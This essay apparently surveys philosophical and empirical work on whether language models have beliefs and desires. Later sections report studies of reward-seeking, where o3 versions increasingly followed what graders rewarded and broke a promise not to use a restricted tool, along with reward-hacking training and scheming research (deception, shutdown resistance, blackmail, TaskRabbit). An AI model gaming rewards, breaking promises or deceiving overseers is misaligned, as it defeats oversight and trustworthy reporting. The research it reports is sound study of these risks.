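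A *representationalist* holds that the model believes Paris is in France only if it has an internal state with that content, and this state contributes to both the sentence and the booking. If the sentence came from a memorised phrase, and the booking from an unrelated routine that matches city names to station codes, the model would not have this belief, however sensible its behaviour. Fodor also expected the parts of a thought to recombine, since anyone who can think that Paris is north of Lyon can also think that Lyon is north of Paris.

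Fred Dretske, another representationalist, cared about how a state came to have its function. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards water with little oxygen, where they are safe. We can say that the magnets represent the direction of safe water, because their function is to indicate it. Dretske denied that the bacteria have beliefs, because he thought belief requires many such systems working together, acquired partly by learning. A language model has many learned states, so on his view it is a much better candidate for having beliefs than a bacterium.

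The Stanford Encyclopedia uses an imagined alien, Rudolfo, to show how theories of belief differ. Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, but nobody knows what is inside his head. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist can say that he believes tax returns are normally due on 15 April, while a representationalist can only call it likely. Language models are almost the opposite case, because researchers can read every number inside them but find their behaviour harder to interpret than Rudolfo's.

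### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed using this access, partly because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs fail with models. For example, economists can pay people to report their credences honestly. Suppose someone reports a credence of x in a statement and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real credence is p, she can expect 1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x² dollars, which is greatest when she reports x = p. This method fails with a model because it can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would want it.

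Herrmann and Levinstein asked whether a model internally marks statements as true or false and uses these marks to determine what it writes. They set four standards for these marks, each a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy:** the marks should be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. Capital cities make a good test. Free will and string theory don't, because there is no agreed answer to check against.
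- **Coherence:** the marks should be consistent with each other and should survive rewording. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" counts as true, so should "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.
- **Uniformity:** researchers should be able to read the marks in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
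- **Use:** the model should rely on the marks. In an imagined example, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then alter its internal state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state.

A state can meet one standard for belief and fail another. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, and the probes were over 80% accurate on common facts. But their sentences included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't coherent enough to be belief. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a state that tracked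 what most Westerners believe could also look coherent.

Later researchers have had more success. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe work that found two truth-related directions in models' activations. One tracks truth in general and carries over to new topics, while the other also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could confuse the two, which would explain the earlier failure. But Friedman and Duede find no consensus on whether such models have beliefs.

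Failing the standards wouldn't prove that a model has no beliefs, because Herrmann and Levinstein chose them partly for their usefulness to researchers. A model trained on lies could have reasonable beliefs that were nearly all false, and so fail the test of accuracy. Another might fail the test of uniformity because it tracked truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not one belief-like state covering both subjects. They also expect what counts as uniform to change as techniques improve, so a superhuman system might fail this standard only because of the limits of our tools.

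### Evidence of representation and of action

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. Belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether the models have these.

Their main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes trained on its activations could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. This doesn't show that the network keeps track of the board. A powerful enough probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the position using rules learned during its own training. Its output would then be accurate even though the network never used the board state. To test whether the network did use it,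 the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a different position, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and the researchers left all the games that began with a particular one of these out of the training data. The network did just as well on those games as on the rest.

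Other evidence comes from models trained on ordinary text. Researchers gave GPT-3 grids of numbers with examples of how to describe positions to the north or east. It then correctly described positions to the south and west, even when the researchers rotated the grids. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combined separately stored facts to answer a question, and found the same internal features active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. This is hard to explain if the model only repeats memorised phrases.

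Some findings are evidence against machine belief. Models that have learned that A is B sometimes fail to answer "A" when asked what B is. Othello-GPT may choose its moves partly by applying thousands of narrow rules, although it also has a model of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations exist but are very complex and depend heavily on context.

The evidence about action is more mixed. In experiments with bargaining games, a version of ChatGPT made more generous offers after it had played the recipient's role. Coding agents, which are language models connected to editors and other tools, now provide much better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when a test fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that a file contains an error and intending to fix it.

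Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. The agents they discuss get their goals from users and start each session without memories of earlier ones. The agents' behaviour also has several sources, including pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear ranking among them. The first two points don't seem decisive, since an employee can want to finish a task her manager chose, and people who forget their beliefs still had them. The mixture of sources is more serious, because it may leave no coherent set of goals for the beliefs to serve. Small changes in wording can also greatly change a model's behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires.

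### Why deception researchers struggle to identify beliefs

The same problem affects research on detecting deception. To deceive someone strategically is to try to give them a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a deception detector, researchers therefore need examples in which they know what a model believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we don't yet have such examples.

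We can attribute beliefs to an agent by taking Dennett's intentional stance. We can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We usually know what animals desire, because most want food and safety, so we can infer their beliefs from their actions. With language models, we are uncertain about both beliefs and desires, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

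A prompt can also at least seem to change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to make it say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so Gemini probably wasn't just following instructions. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case it wasn't lying.

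They contrast this with a prompt that cast Gemini as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini assured the President that everything was secure, but it wrote the scene like fiction, describing its own posture and gaze. After prompts of this kind, it almost always gave its real identity when the researchers told it to stop roleplaying. If Smith and colleagues are right about the first case, a detector that treats both cases as lies would be wrong about at least one.

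Researchers can learn little about a model's beliefs from ordinary conversation, because all the model does there is talk. If an engineer says that a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it, we can infer from her refusal that she thinks it is unsafe. If a model that only converses contradicts itself, we have no separate action to help us judge which statement it believes. The train-booking model is easier to study because it also acts. If it wrote that Paris was in France and then booked a ticket to Brussels, we would have reason to doubt its sincerity or its competence.

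### Believing and merely accepting

Friedman and Duede think the methods for finding beliefs inside a model can't distinguish belief from *acceptance*. To accept something is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A scientist may base her research on a theory she doesn't think is literally true. An accepted statement guides what she does, fits reasonably well with other things she accepts, and may come up in many subjects. An internal state that recorded only acceptance could therefore meet much the same standards as one that recorded belief.

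Friedman and Duede propose distinguishing belief from acceptance by observing behaviour while changing the circumstances. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Researchers could give the train-booking model better evidence about the timetable in one test and make the ticket non-refundable in another. If what the model took for granted changed only in the second test, that would suggest acceptance.

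This test requires care. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes a ladder is stable but checks it before climbing, because a fall would be so dangerous. A model that checked the timetable again before buying an expensive ticket might likewise have believed the timetable all along.

Friedman and Duede support their case with neuroscience research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark through distortions in the electric field around them. Biologists had studied the fish's responses by applying signals across the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they learned that such broad signals mainly served communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. They discovered the mechanism that filters the narrow signals only after learning this. Similarly, a researcher who doesn't know how a model behaves in varied settings may not know what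 to look for inside it.

They don't conclude that research on the internals is useless, and studying behaviour can't replace it. They acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and Block's lookup table would pass any conversational test within its time limit. The most convincing evidence would come from combining the two methods, by altering the supposed belief inside the model and checking that its behaviour changed in the right way across many tasks, stakes and bodies of evidence.

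### Davidson's argument from language

Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that only a creature that can interpret the speech of others can have beliefs. His first main premise is that a creature can't believe anything unless it has the concept of belief, and so understands that it could be mistaken. His second is that it can't have that concept without language. If both are true, dogs, infants and AlphaZero don't have beliefs.

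The first premise seems too demanding. Many developmental psychologists think that children don't recognise that beliefs can be false until they are at least three. If they are right, Davidson would have to say that two-year-olds don't believe anything. The second premise needs an argument, but Davidson's work offers little explicit support for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

Davidson also argued from the content of beliefs. When a dog chases a squirrel and barks up a tree, we say it believes the squirrel is in the tree. But the dog may not know that trees have roots or need water, so Davidson doubted that it has our concept of a tree, or enough other beliefs to give this one a definite content. His critics reply that dogs know a good deal about trees, including how they smell. And a person can believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about it.

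Davidson's arguments are a stronger case against chess programs having beliefs than against language models having them. A language model can write about roots and water, explain what a mistake is, and correct its own mistakes. A follower of Davidson who accepts that it really uses language has much less reason to deny that it has beliefs. But some philosophers deny that language models really use language.

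### Whether a model's words mean anything

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meanings only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions. It concludes that what a model writes is, strictly speaking, meaningless.

They support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it to be the flying kind of bat, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." In fact it is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and assumes that she means the equipment. What she said still seems false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They then extend the point to all words, since sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves. "Boot" can mean part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English, and a speaker's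 intention helps determine which variety she is speaking. (She still can't make a word mean whatever she likes, because she needs some reason to expect her audience to understand.)

One reply to this premise is that a model's words might get their meanings from its linguistic community, just as people can refer to Aristotle without having met him because they use his name as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that this still depends on somebody's intentions. If Sita repeats a remark about a bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, what she reports depends on what that speaker intended.

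In support of the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models trained only on text have no information about the things that words refer to, and so can't intend to refer to them. Goldstein and Levinstein's discussion of representation offers two replies. First, cats cause people to write about cats, and models are trained on that writing, so a causal chain connects cats to the model. Second, carrying information about something doesn't always require a direct causal link. A barometer carries information about a coming storm, although neither causes the other. Some models also process images, and some control robots. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also base the premise on the way models process information, and adding a camera wouldn't by itself answer that argument.

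Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French reading French sentences aloud by their sound. We may doubt that the sentences mean anything when she says them, but she clearly has beliefs. The argument counts against a model's beliefs only because its second premise already denies that the model has the relevant attitudes.

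The argument does weaken the evidence from what a model says, because a meaningless sentence can't be an assertion. That makes the traveller's booking more important. A ticket to the Gare du Nord is some evidence that the model was dealing with Paris in France rather than Paris in Texas. A sceptic could reply that the model made the booking by producing more text, but the ticket is real, and the traveller will arrive in France whatever that text means.

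### Beliefs that can't change

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's work. She holds that anyone who has a belief is obliged to revise it in response to strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. So if a system can't change a state in response to evidence, that state isn't a belief. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, which suggests that it can't change its mind.

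The reply is that a model can learn within a conversation. If the traveller says her train has been cancelled, the model can stop relying on the timetable and look for another route. This supports counting the model's active judgments as beliefs, but it may not support the standing beliefs that Chalmers located in the weights. If Helton is right, the information about Paris in the weights might guide what the model does without being a belief.

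### The charge of imitation

The most familiar objection is that a language model only imitates believers. It was trained on a vast amount of writing by people who believe that Paris is in France, and it learned to produce similar text. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines several arguments of this kind.

One objection is that beliefs are superfluous. We can explain why a language model wrote a sentence by saying that it predicts the next token, without mentioning beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Often they don't compete. Most people accept both kinds of explanation for human behaviour, such as a man walking to the fridge. Predicting the next token may also require reasoning, as when a model has to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore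 Socrates is".

An explanation without beliefs is simpler, but that makes it better only when the explanations are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next token" fits anything a model might write, so it gives us little idea of what the model will do next. If we say that the model believes Paris is in France, we can predict that it will mention passports and choose the right station. But the simpler explanation is sometimes enough. Grzankowski and colleagues think that human descriptions of experience in the training data may fully explain why a model describes experiences of its own, so we would not need to suppose that it has any.

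Emily Bender and colleagues made a stronger version of the charge, arguing that models can't understand language because their training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Herrmann and Levinstein think arguments from the training objective confuse the goal of training with how a system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet we have many true beliefs, at least partly because such beliefs helped our ancestors do so. Similarly, keeping track of where cities are could help a model predict text about travel. A model's training therefore doesn't rule out beliefs, but showing that it has them requires evidence about that particular model.

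The charge of imitation also rests partly on models' mistakes. If a model has some ability, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough. Models fail at some of these tasks, often after a small change of wording, so we should be less confident that they have the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but urge caution about its first premise, because a system can have an ability and fail to show it. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks and don't see its individual letters. Many people make a comparable mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's Ark.

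It is also hard to say which differences between machines and human believers matter. For example, people tend to feel uncomfortable when they encounter evidence against something they believe. A model that never feels this discomfort has no beliefs if the discomfort is part of what belief is, but it may still have them if the discomfort is only a common feature of human believers.

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that our ordinary habit of attributing beliefs to these models gives us some reason to think they have them, though further evidence could overturn it. They limit this conclusion to mental states that we can understand in undemanding terms, and they think belief is one of them. A representationalist may disagree that belief is so undemanding, and would still want to find the state that led the model to book the train.

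## Desire: goals, reward and wanting

The model that booked the traveller's train did what she asked, but it may not have wanted her to reach Paris. A ticket machine would also have sold her the seat, and nobody thinks ticket machines want their customers to reach their destinations.

A desire has the opposite direction of fit from a belief, since the world is supposed to come to match it. A desire also has to move its owner to act. An itinerary that has the traveller in Paris by noon is something for the world to match, but nobody would call it a desire if it were lying forgotten in a drawer, because it wouldn't move anyone to act.

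### What can pass for a desire

A machine's purpose may belong only to the people who built it. The makers of a robot vacuum cleaner want clean rooms, but Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, point out that the robot may have much narrower instructions, such as to turn when it bumps into something. Similarly, a thermostat will turn on the cooling in a cool room if the sun shines on its thermometer. The goal McCarthy attributes to the thermostat, that the room should be OK, therefore describes its makers' aim better than anything in the device.

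A *reward* is a number that a training procedure assigns to a system's behavior and then uses to adjust the system. Rewards help shape the system during training, whereas a desire would be a state the system is in now.

A tendency alone isn't enough for desire either. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a falling stone. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the whole path without mentioning a want. Even some human tendencies aren't desires. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw. It seems odd to say that he would want the radios on if nothing about having them on appealed to him.

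### Three theories of desire

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the main theories of desire to machines. They focus on *language agents*, programs that store observations, goals and plans as text, which a language model reads to decide what to do next. In an experiment, Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and included their answers in its plans.

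On the *dispositional* theory, which its critic Timothy Schroeder calls the standard one, this agent wanted to hold the party. The agent fits Stalnaker's definition because it was disposed to do what would bring the party about if its beliefs were true. Its many conversations had little in common except that they helped bring about the party, so Bennett would also have a reason to explain them by a desire.

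AlphaZero wants to win in the same sense, because it tends to find winning moves whatever its opponent does. The thermostat is a harder case, because it is disposed to warm a cold room but only in one way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a condition under which we ascribe desires to a system only if doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as an artefact does. This would exclude simple devices like the thermostat, whose wiring already explains everything it does.

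Quinn's radios are a problem for the dispositional theory. The philosopher Chris Heathwood responds to such cases by distinguishing a bare disposition from genuine attraction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as attracted to an action when it arrives at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, as the party planner does, and not by habit or quirk.

The agent's goal was also a sentence in a file, which had content and helped to cause what the agent did. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that a representationalist such as Fodor would count it as a desire too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical, and finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It argues that even if a model's words have meaning because of the function they perform, this wouldn't give the model any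 mental states. Likewise, the meaning of the sentence in the file doesn't by itself show that the agent has a desire. The sentence's causal role is better evidence, since the agent would probably not have planned a party without that sentence.

Other philosophers hold a *hedonic* theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. A thermostat and a chess engine presumably feel nothing, so they have no desires on this theory. Whether a language agent has desires then depends on whether it can feel anything, which is a question about consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a person could be moved by duty alone and take no pleasure in it. The theory also becomes circular when combined with a popular account of pleasure, on which an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it to continue.

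Schroeder's own theory draws on neuroscience. It holds, roughly, that a creature desires something if its representation of that thing drives reward-based learning, the process by which behaviour that leads to rewards becomes more likely. A thermostat doesn't learn, so on this theory it has no desires. AlphaZero is a puzzling case because it learned from wins over millions of games, but the training procedure registered those wins, not the network, and the network doesn't learn during a match. The party planner fits Schroeder's theory even less well, because its goal came from a sentence that someone wrote for it, although it clearly has desires on the dispositional theory. But if a person lost the ability to learn from rewards and still looked for food when hungry, most of us would say that she wanted food, which counts in favour of the dispositional theory.

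### Why a system may not want its reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a system produces an output, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This works even if the system doesn't represent the score. A network usually doesn't receive its reward as an input, unlike a dog, which tastes the biscuit it gets for sitting.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Its behaviour in training could be explained by a desire for the coin, a desire to reach the right-hand end, a desire for reward, or a habit of running right with no desire behind it.

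*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) states the general point using a *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every goal that would have earned the same rewards in training. Suppose three situations never came up in training and a goal in this set gives each a different value. We can assign those values to the situations in six ways, and all six resulting goals fit the training record. More training could rule some of them out only if it included those situations.

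Even so, a system might come to want the reward itself. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) treats this as a substantive hypothesis that needs evidence, although it describes it as natural to expect training to produce goals somewhere near the reward. "The reward" is also ambiguous. One system might care about the grader's judgment, another about a sensor reading, and another about a number in a database, and each would cheat in a different way.

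Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this. In one of their examples, a partly trained model was asked for a random odd number, but the request came with a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered "4". To measure this tendency systematically, they controlled the model's beliefs, because, as Smith and colleagues described, we can't infer a model's desires from its behaviour when we are also unsure of its beliefs.

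The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's texts implied that graders reward list comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, which are two ways of writing a repeated operation in code. The other copy's texts reversed these preferences. The researchers counted how often each copy wrote list comprehensions. If the first did so 70% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" would be 40 points. A model that ignored the grader would show no gap in the grader's favour.

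They applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed small. They found the same trend with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. What the model thought the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one.

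The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a model called gpt-oss-120b to *reward-hack*, meaning to get high scores by cheating. This training raised the model's average gap from 33 to 86 points. But a model can reward-hack without seeking reward, for instance if it has learned to skip difficult tests.

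The result is good evidence that a model can come to pursue reward. It is also evidence that this doesn't happen automatically, since reward had already shaped the early version, which had a much smaller gap. The experiment doesn't establish that the late version wanted reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include a model that seeks reward to protect some other goal.

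### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

An agent pursues a *final* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. For example, a superhuman system might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

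Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at getting what he wants. Bostrom allows exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a system that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

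The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact without changing its final goals. The philosopher John Danaher, in an excerpt reproduced in *Superintelligence 9*, sets out the opposing view. If there are moral facts, and believing them is enough to motivate anyone, then a sufficiently intelligent machine would presumably discover those facts and act morally.

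Bostrom gives three answers that don't rely on Hume. The machine's existing desires might be strong enough to override any motivating beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. Danaher expects a committed moral realist to reject the first answer and say that moral beliefs would override the desires instead. He finds the third hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as working like a belief.

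The third answer shows that Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on a belief-desire psychology, even though he often uses its vocabulary. It requires only a system that reliably selects actions as means to some end. We could predict a sand-counting machine's behavior from its final goal whether or not it literally wanted to count sand. Showing that machines have no desires therefore wouldn't prove such a machine impossible, and one can accept the orthogonality thesis without attributing desires to machines.

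### Whether a machine can learn to want

Jebari and Lundborg compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A better map helps you reach a destination but doesn't give you one. They argue that machines can therefore learn beliefs much more readily than desires. I can check my belief that it is raining by looking out of the window, but no observation can confirm a wish for rain. I will come to want rain only if it serves something I already want, or if something outside me, such as natural selection, gives me the desire.

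They call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive, and combines with the belief that salad is nearby to produce a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position can produce a desire to move a particular pawn, but not much else. If it had the broader desire to win chess matches, they say, it would try to persuade people to play against it. Since narrow desires can't produce broader ones, they conclude that a specialised machine can't turn itself into a general agent just by getting better at its speciality.

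Jebari and Lundborg consider an objection from the physicist Max Tegmark, who describes a computer playing a maze game in which it has to save sheep from a wolf. It can't save them if the wolf kills its character, so it seems to acquire a desire for self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg reply that the computer has only learned which moves score well in that maze, and wouldn't avoid a different predator.

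Language-model agents are a good test of Jebari and Lundborg's argument. Predicting the next token looks as narrow a task as winning at chess, yet developers have turned models trained on it into agents that will pursue almost any goal a user types. Jebari and Lundborg can accept this, because the agents didn't become general by themselves. Posttraining, an outside influence, gives the model something like a desire to do what users ask, which is about as productive as a desire can be.

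But once a model has that general disposition, it acquires new goals as easily as new beliefs. It receives both "My train has been cancelled" and "Get me to Paris" as text. The argument also doesn't rule out desires that developers instil by accident. The growing grader gap in o3 seems to be an example, since its developers presumably didn't set out to make it care what graders think. Jebari and Lundborg do distinguish creating a general agent by accident from a machine turning itself into one. They think such an accident is unlikely but don't defend that view.

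### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues tried to make Dennett's stances precise. Their method compares two ways of predicting a system's behaviour, treating it as a *device* that follows rules linking inputs to outputs or as an *agent* that pursues a goal. The agent description assigns probability A to what the system actually did, and the device description assigns it probability D. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is A/(A + D), which is 0.8 when A is 0.02 and D is 0.005. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because "keep the temperature near the setting" and "heat when it is below the setting" are about equally simple. A Go-playing network is much easier to describe as wanting to win than by its weights.

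*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better we can predict its behaviour if we assume it has a particular goal than if we guess at random. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. It can see the cheese, and runs towards it 80% of the time.

1. Choose a goal to test. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1.
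2. Work out how mice with this goal would behave at every level of competence. The formula is P(towards cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β). When β is 0 the mouse runs at random, and as β grows it misses the cheese less and less often. MacDermott and colleagues use this formula because it assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond its level of success.
3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. A probability of 0.8 requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
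4. Calculate the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to what the mouse does. This is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
5. Subtract the same figure for a random guess, which is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that ran at random would score 0. A mouse that ran to the cheese 80% of the time would score 0.19, and so would one that ran away from it 80% of the time, because the score measures how strongly behaviour depends on a goal, whether the mouse pursues it or avoids it. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and the score is always zero for outcomes that the system can't affect.

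The result depends heavily on which outcomes we choose to test. If we allow goals about the system's own actions, anything that behaves predictably, including Dennett's lectern, gets the maximum score, because we can say that it wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. We would have to measure its effects on something else, such as whether travellers reach Paris. A low score may mean only that we tested the wrong goal.

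Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), criticise this measure and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think that looking for goals inside a system has similar problems, because it is unclear what would mark a state as a goal. The observer does choose which goals to test, but the resulting score is a fact about the system and its surroundings. Dennett similarly said that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but not whether it works.

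### Tests on language models

A system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it isn't really trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They define goal-directedness as (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀), where R is how well a model does, R₀ is how well random choices would do, and R* is how well the model would do if it fully used its abilities.

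In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements were unreliable. Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by testing separately how accurately each model could measure a single block. If random towers average 15 cm, a model's towers average 17 cm, and its measuring skill should have allowed 18 cm, the model scores 2/3.

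Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, didn't fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little. Everitt and colleagues describe this as a lack of willingness, but a model might be able to do each part of a task but be bad at combining them. The goals also came from the prompt, so the scores measure how fully a model pursues a goal it is given, not whether it has goals of its own.

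In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. We would expect this from an agent that wants the key as a means of reaching the goal.

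The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. On another grid, which had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It may have learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting. On a dispositional theory, we could call this a weak desire for keys, but it looks more like the disposition to turn on radios in Quinn's example than like a reason for choosing a route.

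Probes of the model's activations recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map even when the map was inaccurate. The probes therefore help to distinguish a model with the wrong map from one that isn't heading for the goal, which is often impossible from behaviour alone.

### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) think that researchers have been too quick to attribute desires to language models. They compare attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language with research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want it to have.

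Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he studied recordings of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs. Nim's most famous "sentence" was sixteen signs long and mostly repeated the signs for "give", "orange", "me" and "eat", so he may simply have learned to keep signing until he got an orange.

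Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming. Much of the evidence is anecdotal. For example, many people have heard that GPT-4 tricked a worker on TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but fewer know that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser. Studies often lack proper controls, and in some, researchers told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. Some results also sound alarming mainly because of how they are framed. If a model wavers between instructions to finish its work and to shut down, researchers may report that it resists being shut down, although nobody would worry if it wavered in the same way between recommending two desserts.

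They also object to describing models as "willing" to cause harm or as "pretending". An actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone, and we can't tell from his performance how he will behave offstage.

A defender of the research can accept most of this and still keep the mental terms. Saying that the gangster in the play wants revenge makes sense and helps us follow what he does. If a model plays a character consistently, and that character is what users meet, the character's desires may matter whatever else is true of the model. It is also hard to see how anyone could study deception without mental terms, because deceiving people means trying to give them a false belief. And controls matter less for some purposes. A single clear case refutes the claim that a model never blackmails anyone, although we can't infer from it how often the model would.

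The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro calls the opposite mistake the mimicry trap. People who have decided in advance that something can't be intelligent admit that it performs well, but dismiss the performance as imitation. He finds this in some eighteenth-century readers' responses to the poet Phillis Wheatley, and in some debates about animals and language models.

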